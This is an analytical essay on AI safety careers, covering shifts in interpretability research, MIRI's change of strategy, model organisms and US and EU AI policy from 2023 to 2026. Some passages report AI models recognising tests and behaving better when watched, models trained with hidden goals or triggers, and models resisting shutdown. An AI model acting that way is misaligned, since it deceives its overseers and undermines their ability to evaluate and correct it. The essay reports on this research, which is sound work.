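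The graduate's case differs from the model because the company job lasts two years, not three. They would then specialise in year 3, before learning whether the reversal had happened. Suppose their general skills let them learn a second area in one more year with no lasting loss, while a narrow specialist would need two years and stay 40 per cent less effective. Over 8 years, the company job would be the better choice if the probability of a reversal were above 0.48. Over 20 years, the threshold would be 0.22. If the graduate instead found switching as slow and damaging as the specialist does, the company job would not be better over either period, whatever the probability. So besides estimating the chance that interpretability will fail, the graduate needs to ask people who have changed fields whether managing people made the new field easier to learn.

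## How often promising research directions have been overturned

The calculation for the mathematics graduate depends on the probability that some other line of work will overtake interpretability. Nobody can measure that probability directly, but AI safety researchers have changed course several times since 2000, and many have written about what they used to believe and why they stopped.

These changes differ in depth. A change of method replaces the tools but keeps the goal, as when an interpretability team drops one technique for reading a model's internal activity and adopts another. A change of agenda abandons the goal or ranks it well below another. A change of sign happens when people conclude that the work does harm. Bostrom's definition of a crucial consideration concerns the value of a high-level subgoal, so it covers changes of agenda and sign but not of method. A change of method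 can still be a reversal for someone who knows only the old tool.

### Sparse autoencoders and the return to neurons

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network by breaking it into parts that people can understand. The obvious parts are neurons, each of which performs simple arithmetic. But early researchers found neurons that seemed to respond to several unrelated things, such as one in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones to represent unrelated concepts.

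A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a model that learns to rebuild another model's internal activity from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hoped that each feature would correspond to one readable concept. Scaling SAEs to larger models became one of two main goals for Google DeepMind's interpretability team. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes training an SAE on one of Meta's models and labelling its features automatically.

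In 2025 the evidence turned against SAEs. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs helped to detect harmful intent in prompts unlike those used in training. The SAEs did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on a model's internal activity, and the team decided to put less effort into SAE research. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) had hoped that SAEs would outperform simpler methods. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that SAEs looked promising for tasks such as spotting poor-quality data until simpler methods achieved similar results. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how good results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once the researchers tried hard to find a strong alternative to compare them with.

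A later experiment suggested that SAEs might also be missing most of the features they were meant to find. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data with known features, and SAEs recovered 9 per cent of them.

Up to this point only the method had changed. In December 2025 the Google DeepMind team went further, announcing in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and would work on problems that mattered for making advanced AI go well. It would measure progress by proxy tasks, which are tests on today's models that stand in for the real goal. Bilal Chughtai, the former cosmology student who had taken the general route into the field, co-wrote the paper with seven others.

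The team's main example was Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The usual tests for misaligned behaviour showed a rate of 0 per cent, because the model had become good at recognising tests and behaved well during them. Interpretability researchers then subtracted a "steering vector", a direction in the model's internal activity associated with recognising a test, and the rate rose to about 8 per cent. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not beat it despite years of work on them.

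The team also thought it could have learned this sooner. It had judged SAEs by how accurately they rebuilt a model's activity using few features, but nobody knew how much accuracy was enough. The team felt it had learned little in the first six months after Anthropic's 2023 paper about whether SAEs would lead to readable models. It learned much more once it tried SAEs on practical tasks. A specialist who wants to notice early that a method is failing therefore needs a test that the method could clearly fail.

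The pragmatic turn was partly a change of agenda. The team gave up complete reverse engineering as its own goal, but called it one bet among several and did not ask others to stop. It still valued SAEs for finding things nobody had thought to look for. Neel Nanda, one of the field's founding figures, was blunter, telling Wiblin in an 80,000 Hours interview that the most ambitious vision he once had for the field is probably dead.

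Meanwhile, the case for analysing neurons was getting stronger. In January 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) showed that explanations of a language model's behaviour could be as sparse with neurons as with SAE features, so researchers could trace a computation without training a second model. In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* made a much stronger claim. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found in 2023 that only about 1.7 per cent of neurons were interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata, by then at Goodfire, estimated that in one open language model about 90 per cent had one main function, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Another 7 per cent or so had two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained.

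Cammarata helped find the original evidence for superposition and now thinks the field misread it. The last layer of the old image model had almost no readable neurons. After ordinary improvements to the model's architecture, with its size and training data unchanged, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to read. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a compatible result for language models by looking at what each neuron contributes to the output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they report that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

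Understanding individual neurons is not enough to understand a whole model, however. Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested how few neurons a model could keep in use without its predictions getting much worse. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) objected that the figures from this test came from one model, and repeated it on 23. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each word or part of a word fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Explaining everything a large model does would therefore still mean following a huge number of neurons. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) also pointed out that outsiders cannot tell whether the techniques apply to companies'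 unpublished architectures, though some of the work probably carries over. Cammarata calls the whole account a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

Neurons have not clearly passed the kind of test that SAEs failed. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons are usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, although neurons need no training and can steer a model about as well as trained methods. If the field judged neurons as it judged SAEs in 2025, it might do less work on them too.

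Some researchers object to judging research this way. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that when interpretability has to compete with simple methods on practical measures, researchers keep the work that scores well and drop work that produced understanding. Cammarata's results lend this objection some support, because researchers found them by studying networks directly for many months. But Anthropic has since moved towards practical work as well. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explained on 3 December that its interpretability team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes tools for looking inside them more urgent.

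A graduate who joined the field in late 2023 to work on SAEs would therefore have seen a leading team turn away from them in 2025, and would have needed another tool within about two years. A graduate who spent those two years at an ordinary company would have avoided SAEs, but would not have had reliable advice about what to use instead. In late 2025 they would have heard that neurons were a poor place to look, and within a year that advice was in serious doubt.

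### MIRI's move from mathematics to politics

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, has spent most of its existence trying to make smarter-than-human AI safe. But according to its January 2024 strategy update, Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to bring about such AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the organisation turned to making AI share human goals. By its own later standards, MIRI would have done more harm the more it had succeeded at its original aim.

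From about 2006 to 2012, MIRI concentrated on building communities concerned with reasoning well and with threats to humanity's survival. In 2013 it turned to the mathematics of agent foundations, and in 2017 to research directions that involved much more engineering. By December 2020 Nate Soares, one of its leaders, had written that the 2017 effort had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. MIRI spent the next two years looking for better plans, and in 2023 it made policy and communications its top priority.

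MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* gives two reasons. MIRI had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve the alignment problem in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to halt development of the most advanced AI for a very long time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of MIRI's staff had expected, while officials and the public took warnings of extinction more seriously. In an autumn 2023 poll, most of MIRI's researchers forecast when human-level AI would arrive, and their median forecast was nine years away.

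The change of agenda therefore depended as much on forecasts of AI progress and on politics as on the mathematics. Nobody had proved that agent foundations could not work, but Yudkowsky and Soares thought it was unlikely to produce significant results soon enough. Someone who agreed with them about the research but expected to have 40 years could have carried on. People who choose a slow agenda are relying on a forecast that there will be enough time for it to produce results.

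In June 2024 MIRI parted ways with its Agent Foundations team. It had considered changing the team's focus, or letting it continue under MIRI's legal umbrella as an independent group with its own funding, but decided against both (MIRI, 2024). MIRI still praised the team's work, and the researchers planned to continue independently.

One reader of MIRI (2024) criticised that decision, asking why an organisation that wanted a pause in AI development would not support the research that the pause was supposed to leave time for. An employee, commenting on MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, called the Agent Foundations team a "slam dunk at the time" because many of its ideas had become basic to how people discuss agency in AI. The same employee thought that a research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet even though it produced essentially nothing. On this view, ending an agenda doesn't show that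 starting it was a mistake.

Others questioned the new direction. In a dissenting note attached to the 2024 strategy, one staff member expected research to remain MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and wanted more technical work that could support safety standards, including work that drew on agent foundations. A reader predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would put people off technical research, in which case the new strategy would do more harm than good.

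MIRI changed direction largely by changing its staff. MIRI (2024) reported in its end-of-year update that it had spent the past year hiring and training people for communications and technical governance. Its $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years, allowed it to do this gradually. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski, a former member of the Agent Foundations team, described being without a job for over a month and not yet having secured any funding. MIRI survived its change of agenda, but some of its specialists were left without work, which is the problem with relying on the field as a whole to hedge against a research direction failing.

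### Model organisms, an agenda that lasted

Unlike these cases, some agendas in AI safety have continued rather than collapsing within a few years. One example is research on model organisms, which are AI models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study misbehaviour with a known cause. The 80,000 Hours review of technical careers listed them in about 2023 as a way to understand the dangers of misaligned AI.

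Two years later, Google DeepMind's team cited better techniques for making model organisms as one reason for the pragmatic turn. In one exercise the team mentioned, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and colleagues who did not know the goal practised finding it. In 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues used a deliberately misaligned model to test a new tool that describes a model's internal activity in ordinary language (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). AI agents with the tool investigated the model more successfully than agents without it. Six months later, Shone and Dunlap tested their neuron methods on model organisms with hidden triggers and other implanted faults.

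The model organisms agenda has kept its value while the tools of interpretability changed, apparently because anyone with a new tool for finding hidden behaviour needs a model whose hidden behaviour is already known. A person who learned to build model organisms in 2023 could have helped with work on SAEs, steering vectors and neurons in turn. This knowledge is specialised, but several competing groups need it, so its value depends less on any one of them succeeding.

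Three years is a short time, though, and researchers can keep using something that misleads them. A fault that people implant may differ from one that develops on its own during training. Google DeepMind warns of a similar danger with proxy tasks. A lie detector that detects only open plans to lie could score perfectly on a test and still miss real deception. If tools that work on model organisms fail on naturally misaligned models, this agenda could lose much of its value as well.

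Neurons themselves are a second exception. The field largely gave up on them for about three years, and anyone who kept studying them would have looked stubborn until 2026. Specialists who leave an agenda as soon as the majority turns against it will sometimes leave one that recovers.

### Which skills carried over

Subhash Kantamneni led the 2025 study that found little use for SAEs. A year later he was one of three equal first authors of Anthropic's work on natural language autoencoders, which the company used in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Like an SAE, a natural language autoencoder converts a model's internal activity into a restricted form and then reconstructs it. One copy of the model describes the activity in words, and another tries to reconstruct it from the description. His knowledge of how to test autoencoders was probably still useful, although the features of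 particular SAEs no longer mattered.

Google DeepMind's team says the skills it found useful after its pivot include working with a model's internal activity, investigating one behaviour in depth, and forming and testing hypotheses when nobody knows the right answer. The team had an interest in concluding that its members were still valuable, but the projects it cites, such as finding out why models resist being shut down, do use these skills.

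| Skill | Did it carry over? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Designing experiments and choosing fair comparisons | Yes | Kantamneni went from testing SAEs to helping build a new method |
| Engineering with a model's internal activity | Yes, to other technical work | Google DeepMind's team names it first among its strengths |
| Writing for a wide audience | Yes | Yudkowsky and Soares went from leading research to writing a bestselling book |
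| Tuning SAEs to be accurate with few features | Mostly no | Linear probes and steering vectors do not need it |
| The mathematics of agent foundations | Not within MIRI | The team left to continue the work independently |

Of the skills that carried over, only experiment design and writing are general. Engineering with a model's internal activity has little use outside AI, but people working on several agendas have needed it, including those who trained SAEs and those who now study neurons. The company job would teach the graduate to write and analyse data, but not this kind of engineering.

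Writing helped MIRI's leaders make the largest change of direction in any of these cases. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that an article by Yudkowsky in *TIME* was the magazine's most visited page for a week in 2023, and that the book he published with Soares in 2025 was an instant bestseller. But they had studied AI risk for many years, and a good writer who knew nothing about it could not have taken their place. Their success is therefore evidence for combining a general skill with specialised knowledge.

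### A rough rate

We can turn these cases into a rate by dividing the number of changes by the years in which they could have happened. MIRI has existed for 26 years, mechanistic interpretability has had about six since the early work on image models in 2020, and model organisms have had about three since 80,000 Hours listed them, for a total of about 35 years.

The number of changes depends on what counts as a change. A strict count gives two, MIRI's reversal around 2003 and its change of agenda in 2023. A middle count gives four, adding the failure of MIRI's engineering-heavy research by 2020 and the pragmatic turn in interpretability. A broad count gives ten, adding MIRI's other changes of focus in about 2006, 2013 and 2017, the move from neurons to SAEs in 2023, the move away from SAEs in 2025 and the return to neurons in 2026.

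If changes come at a constant average rate of r a year, the chance of at least one in T years is 1 − e^(−rT). Four changes in 35 years give an r of 0.114, so the chance of at least one in three years is 1 − e^(−0.343), or 29 per cent.

| What counts as a change | Changes in 35 years | Average gap | Chance of one within 3 years | Chance of one within 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear changes of agenda or sign | 2 | 17.5 years | 16% | 37% |
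| Disputed changes of agenda as well | 4 | about 9 years | 29% | 60% |
| Every change of method or focus | 10 | 3.5 years | 58% | 90% |

The middle row gives the most reasonable general estimate of the chance that an agenda will be overturned. In the earlier model with a lasting loss, general training was justified if this chance was at least 58 per cent for an 8-year career, or 30 per cent for a 20-year career. The middle row's three-year figure is about half the 8-year threshold and about equal to the 20-year one. The bottom row is more relevant to a graduate who plans to learn only one technique, because a change of method could make most of that training useless. It is largely irrelevant to a graduate who learns several ways of working with models' internal activity.

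All of these figures are very rough. Even if everyone agreed that there had been four changes, and the rate was constant, the 95 per cent interval for the three-year figure would run from about 9 to 58 per cent. MIRI also accounts for 26 of the 35 years, and its willingness to rethink its strategy may not be typical.

How cases are chosen also affects the result. Dramatic changes attract attention and long explanations, so they are overrepresented among well-known cases. Model organisms are included here because they lasted, which lowers the apparent rate of overturned directions, but nobody knows how much one such case should correct for the excess of dramatic changes. Agendas that failed quietly, when a few people stopped publishing and took other jobs, are missing.

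A list made before the outcomes were known avoids part of this problem. In about 2023, 80,000 Hours named seven broad approaches, among them interpretability, AI control, threat modelling and robustness. All four still had researchers in 2025, by the counts of people and papers discussed earlier, which suggests that broad agendas seldom disappear within two years. However, more narrowly defined agendas will fail more often. Interpretability would count as a success on this list even though its most popular tool fell out of favour and two leading teams gave up their original goal.

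The count also depends on disputes that may never be settled. Someone who agrees with Cammarata could say that ambitious interpretability never failed and that teams left it just before it began to work, while someone who agrees with Nanda could say that it failed years before anyone admitted it. Agent foundations failed if the test was producing a solution before powerful AI arrived, but not if the test was producing ideas that others use.

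The average may understate the current pace, because every change in interpretability except the first doubts about neurons has come since 2023. Interpretability has had one change of agenda in the roughly three years since then, and at that rate the chance of another within three years is 63 per cent. One event is almost no basis for a rate, but researchers have more reasons to change what they study as AI systems change faster. The graduate will probably see a change of method during a two-year research post. A change of agenda in that time is a serious possibility, but less likely than not.

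## How influence has moved between AI companies and governments

The mathematics graduate may pick a research agenda that lasts and still have no influence where the important decisions are made. Since 2023, influence has moved several times between AI companies and governments, and between offices of the same government.

Two hypothetical careers illustrate the effect of shifts in influence between AI companies and governments. An engineer joins an AI company in 2023 to test whether its models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. The same year, a policy specialist finishes training in Washington on how the US Commerce Department and its agencies set technical standards.

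### Promises and a new institute

In 2023 the companies had most of the leverage, because no American law specified how they had to test their models. Under President Biden, the leading companies volunteered to share details of their models with the government and follow its guidelines on testing, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Biden's executive order of October 2023, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), called for standardised evaluations of AI systems and required developers of the largest models to report the results of their safety tests. In November the Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute, which later signed voluntary agreements with major developers to test their models before release.

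The order suited the specialist very well because it gave many agencies tasks with deadlines, and few people knew both the subject and the offices responsible. The engineer's skills also became more valuable, since the new institute and its British counterpart needed people who had tested advanced models. But the engineer would have taken a large pay cut to join either, while the specialist could have earned more by joining a company's policy team.

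### A revocation that left the testing in place

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed another order (text on CounselStack) revoking further AI policies that he considered barriers to innovation. The specialist's detailed knowledge of the 2023 order lost most of its value after less than 15 months. Trump also froze most federal civilian hiring on his first day and extended the freeze until October, so the specialist could not easily move to another agency.

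In June 2025 the AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said others had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. But he also said CAISI would evaluate commercial AI systems and make sure they met national security standards.

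The voluntary testing agreements survived the change of president. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says CAISI's tests concentrate on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and traces them to the Biden administration. The engineer could therefore have done much the same work before and after the change. The specialist still knew how to write a standard and get agencies to agree on it, but had to justify the work to officials who distrusted the word "safety".

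### From Commerce to the intelligence agencies

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order on advanced AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directed agencies to develop a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyberattacks, and let the director of the National Security Agency decide which models were powerful enough for special treatment. Developers could volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order stated that its section on releasing models did not authorise compulsory licensing.

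Trump had planned to sign a broader version of the order on 21 May. He postponed the signing, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and others in the technology industry (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models* reports that the final version cut the review period from 90 days to 30, but still calls the order the administration's biggest step towards regulating AI. The government had more say over new models than before, even though industry had weakened the order.

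In June the Commerce Department also used an existing power, imposing export controls on Anthropic's new models because they could carry out cyberattacks, as The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reports. The controls effectively forced Anthropic to take Mythos and Fable off the market, according to *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report. Lutnick lifted the controls by the end of the month, saying he was satisfied with the company's safety plans. The administration thus showed that it could keep a model off the market during the same month in which it disclaimed any licensing requirement.

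CAISI lost influence while the government gained it. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) says that officials stopped the centre from publishing its results after more than 40 evaluations. The Standing is a small website, but an Associated Press story on ABC News confirms that publication stopped. Davis Wright Tremaine had expected CAISI's technical expertise to remain in demand, but when the White House launched a programme in July to coordinate the repair of software vulnerabilities, it did not name CAISI among the federal bodies involved.

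The engineer now had skills that the NSA needed, but using them there would require a security clearance. At the company, the engineer might learn little about how the government had judged a model. The order provides for sharing assessments with developers only "as appropriate", and the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) warns that developers may learn little about the tests and have little chance to challenge the results. The specialist's contacts at CAISI were much less useful than a year earlier. A colleague who had studied export controls, which few people treated as AI safety policy in 2023, would suddenly have become much more useful.

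### An accord, three bills and an election

In Europe, governments gained leverage through law. Since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An AI company that sells there needs people who can produce test results and defend them, which helps the engineer. The specialist could advise a company on the rules but would first have to learn a different legal system.

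Congress moved more slowly. In July, members of both parties proposed the original FRONTIER Act, which would have required independent audits and reports of serious incidents, and set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus and reported that Trump still opposed regulation.

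On 29 September, Trump instead signed a voluntary accord with six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Like Biden three years earlier, he relied on voluntary commitments, asking the companies for "tremendous self-policing".

The accord left the companies to police themselves, but the White House soon became more involved. In October Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, took charge of its AI policy (DiMolfetta 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). Clayton's new task force began work on a 120-day schedule and told companies to report incidents (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on deadlines. Each company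 is to hire an outside safety auditor by 31 December, and control standards and board reviews have January deadlines (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The companies must also set up internal teams to monitor their models, but they face no penalty for missing a deadline (Faisal 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

The midterm elections in November moved some leverage back to Congress. Democrats won both chambers and will take control in January. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects them to be more willing to regulate AI than Republicans, who had followed Trump's lead, but warns that the White House may resist. Congress would need a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override a veto by Trump.

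*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals that were under consideration by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who would test the models | Main feature |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
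| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | The government could limit how fast capabilities grow |

On 30 November, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which calls for a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside companies, limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control over the pace of development. Anthropic had already begun working with such outside evaluators voluntarily. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes an unfriendly reception outside the company.

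By December the engineer could work for a company that needed internal monitors or for an auditor that needed people who understood models. If the specialist had stayed in Washington and got to know congressional staff, the election would have made those contacts more valuable. But part of the specialist's knowledge would already have been out of date if it covered only the July version of FRONTIER, because the revised bill drops the aim of replacing state rules with uniform national ones.

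### What stops people from changing sides

Some people have moved successfully between AI companies and government. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, became chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, and Jade Leung left OpenAI to become the institute's chief technology officer. Paul Christiano, another former OpenAI researcher, led AI safety work at the US AI Safety Institute, whose first director, Elizabeth Kelly, later joined Anthropic. All four were senior and well known, so their moves do not show how easily an ordinary engineer or policy specialist could do the same.

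Collin Burns had the kind of background the engineer would offer. He had been a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic before the Commerce Department chose him to lead CAISI in April 2026. According to the *Washington Post*, as quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), he started on a Monday and the White House forced him out that Thursday because officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic. In Mitchell's milder account, the department changed its mind before Burns had finished the formalities of joining.

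Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the defence secretary had declared the company a supply-chain risk. The NSA was reportedly using one of Anthropic's models at the time, but the government would not let a former Anthropic employee run the office that tested the company's models. Someone with the same skills who had worked elsewhere might have kept the job, so the choice of company can affect a person's later options as much as the choice of specialism.

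Chris Fall, who replaced Burns, got the job partly because of his government background. He came from the Department of Energy, where he had directed the Office of Science during Trump's first term. He resigned in July after about three months, and the head of CAISI's parent agency took over as acting director.

There are also formal barriers, which affect the two people differently:

- **Pay.** The main federal pay scale stops just below $200,000 a year, and AI companies often pay experienced engineers several times as much.
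- **Conflicts of interest.** Federal officials may not take part in decisions that affect their own finances. An engineer with shares in an AI company would have to sell them or stay out of decisions about it, and shares in an unlisted company can be hard to sell. A former official may never represent a company before the government on a specific matter in which they took a substantial part, so the specialist could not use some of their contacts in the way an employer might hope.
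- **Citizenship.** Most federal jobs are open only to Americans, and foreigners can't normally get a full security clearance. EU institutions likewise hire mainly citizens of member countries.
- **Clearances.** Vetting often takes months, and people generally cannot apply on their own. An agency or contractor has to sponsor them.
- **Few posts.** The American testing centre, which has since changed its name again to include "Super Intelligence", gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. If each employee costs $250,000, that pays for 40 people at most. The National Science Foundation, a much larger employer of technical staff, has lost about a third of its workforce since the start of 2025, according to AIP.

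The June order directed the government to expand the ways it hires cybersecurity specialists, so people with security skills may find it easier to get a government job than people who test models for other dangers. The graduate can find out early whether they could get a security clearance or hold a federal job, which is much easier than predicting who will control AI policy in five years.

### Skills for both sides or knowledge of one institution

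These years can be read as a reason to learn skills that both companies and governments need. Almost every arrangement since 2023 has depended on people who can test models. Biden's institute needed them, the NSA needs them for its classified process, and the accord requires auditors. The three bills differ on whether government staff or independent organisations should do the testing, but the engineer could work for either. Someone who can explain the results to officials also has an advantage, because people who don't understand what a test showed can't make sense of banning a model or lifting the ban.

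These specialised skills are portable, like the knowledge of model organisms that several competing research groups needed. The graduate would be more likely to learn them in a research post that includes testing models than at an ordinary growing company, although the company might teach clear writing better.

On another reading, a few people settle the important questions quickly, and anyone not already in place misses the chance. Trump signed the weaker order twelve days after he was due to sign the broader one, and a few phone calls seem to have made the difference. The June order gave agencies 30 or 60 days for most tasks. Even the fast route into AI safety that 80,000 Hours' adviser recommends takes three months, so a newcomer who started preparing on the day of the order would have finished after those deadlines.

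*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement from Anthropic's head of federal affairs. He explains that policymakers wanted to see the company's ideas in the form of a bill, so his team drafted one and shared it with a few congressional offices already working on the subject. To get that request and act on it, the team had to know the offices and how to draft a law, as well as knowing a lot about AI.

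Despite its access, Anthropic did not get the law it had drafted. After the text leaked in October, Hashim (2026) called it much weaker than FRONTIER in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* and argued that it could close off a clear opportunity for stronger regulation. Two months later, the three proposals before Congress were stronger than the draft, and Amodei was asking for more than it had contained. The draft was an early attempt, so the same team may still influence the final law.

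People who leave AI companies can also influence governments. Senators from both parties were negotiating a safety bill in September largely because an Anthropic researcher had resigned over fears of uncontrolled AI, according to people LaCasse cites in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. The researcher's influence came from technical credibility and a willingness to leave. Resigning to gain influence would be a poor career plan, since a person can do it only once and few resignations get such attention.

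A simple calculation shows where the two readings differ. Suppose someone with portable skills does work worth 7 wherever the decisions are made, while someone who has spent years inside one institution does work worth 10 if that institution makes the decisions and 3 if it does not. Specialising in the institution is then better only if the chance that it will make the decisions is above 4/7, or about 57 per cent. If the person with portable skills arrives too late to achieve anything half the time, their work is worth 3.5 on average, and specialising is better if that chance is above about 7 per cent.

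The record since 2023 makes it hard to be 57 per cent sure of any single office. A specialist who bet on the AI Safety Institute would have seen the order behind much of its work revoked in January 2025 and the NSA take over the most sensitive testing in June 2026. Two changes in about three years is faster than the rough rate at which research agendas changed, although two events are too few for a reliable estimate. An election caused the first change, and election dates are known in advance, so the specialist could have prepared for it.

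General knowledge of how the federal government works is more likely to stay useful than knowledge of one office. A specialist who understands budgets, rule-making and congressional committees could use that knowledge at Commerce, at a think tank or on the staff of a new Democratic committee chair. It would have remained useful after each change so far, even if the specialist had to find a new job.

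The case for being in place early is much stronger for writing rules than for carrying them out. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider too slow given the pace of AI. But if Congress passed the act, that delay would give agencies time to recruit evaluators and decide which tests a model has to pass. The graduate could spend a year or so testing models and be useful by then, but would be too late to influence the text of a bill that Congress takes up in January.

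A sensible compromise for the graduate would be to specialise in testing models while getting to know one government well enough to work there later. That might mean writing up results for officials, answering a public consultation or spending a few months in a congressional office. This would take some time away from research, and the graduate would still know less about Congress than the specialist does. But if influence shifts again while the graduate is in the research post, they would know which officials to contact and have test results to show them.

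## What changing direction costs researchers, and who does best in fast-moving fields

If interpretability fails, or if the important decisions move somewhere that needs a different kind of expert, the mathematics graduate will have to change direction. The career model assumed that specialists who do so might be 40 per cent less effective afterwards, based only on a rough comparison with wages. Researchers who study science itself have better evidence, because some have measured what happens to scientists' work when they move to a new subject, and others have examined whether specialists or generalists do better when a field speeds up.

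### The pivot penalty

The largest of these studies covers 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, measured how far each paper departed from its authors' recent work. They counted how often a paper cited each journal, and did the same for everything the author had published in the previous three years. If the list a holds the counts for the new paper and the list b the counts for the earlier ones, then

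pivot size = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two lists. It equals 1 when an author cites the same journals in the same proportions as before, so the pivot size is 0. When the lists share no journals, the pivot size is 1. An author who used to cite two journals equally and now cites one of them and a third equally has a pivot size of 0.5. For papers with several authors, the researchers averaged the authors' scores.

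Three people who wrote about COVID-19 in 2020 show what the numbers mean. One had mainly studied crime statistics before writing about forecasting the epidemic, a pivot of 0.95. Another had worked on immune responses to HIV and influenza and moved to work on a COVID vaccine (0.51). The third was already studying a related coronavirus in camels (0.18).

A paper counted as a hit if its citations put it in the top 5 per cent for its field and year. The hit rate fell from 7.4 per cent for the smallest pivots to 2.2 per cent for the largest, a drop known as the pivot penalty. Average citations also fell, from about 30 per cent above the norm for the field and year to about 55 per cent below it.

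These figures leave out papers that never appeared in a journal. Hill and colleagues also followed 1.07 million preprints from 2015 to 2018. Journals eventually published nearly all of those with the smallest pivots but only two thirds of those with the largest. If the same was true of the older papers, a manuscript with a very large pivot had about a 1.5 per cent chance of becoming a hit.

Inventors also face a penalty for changing direction. Patents that depart further from an inventor's earlier ones receive fewer citations and add less to the share price of the company that owns them. So the penalty probably doesn't come only from academic fashion.

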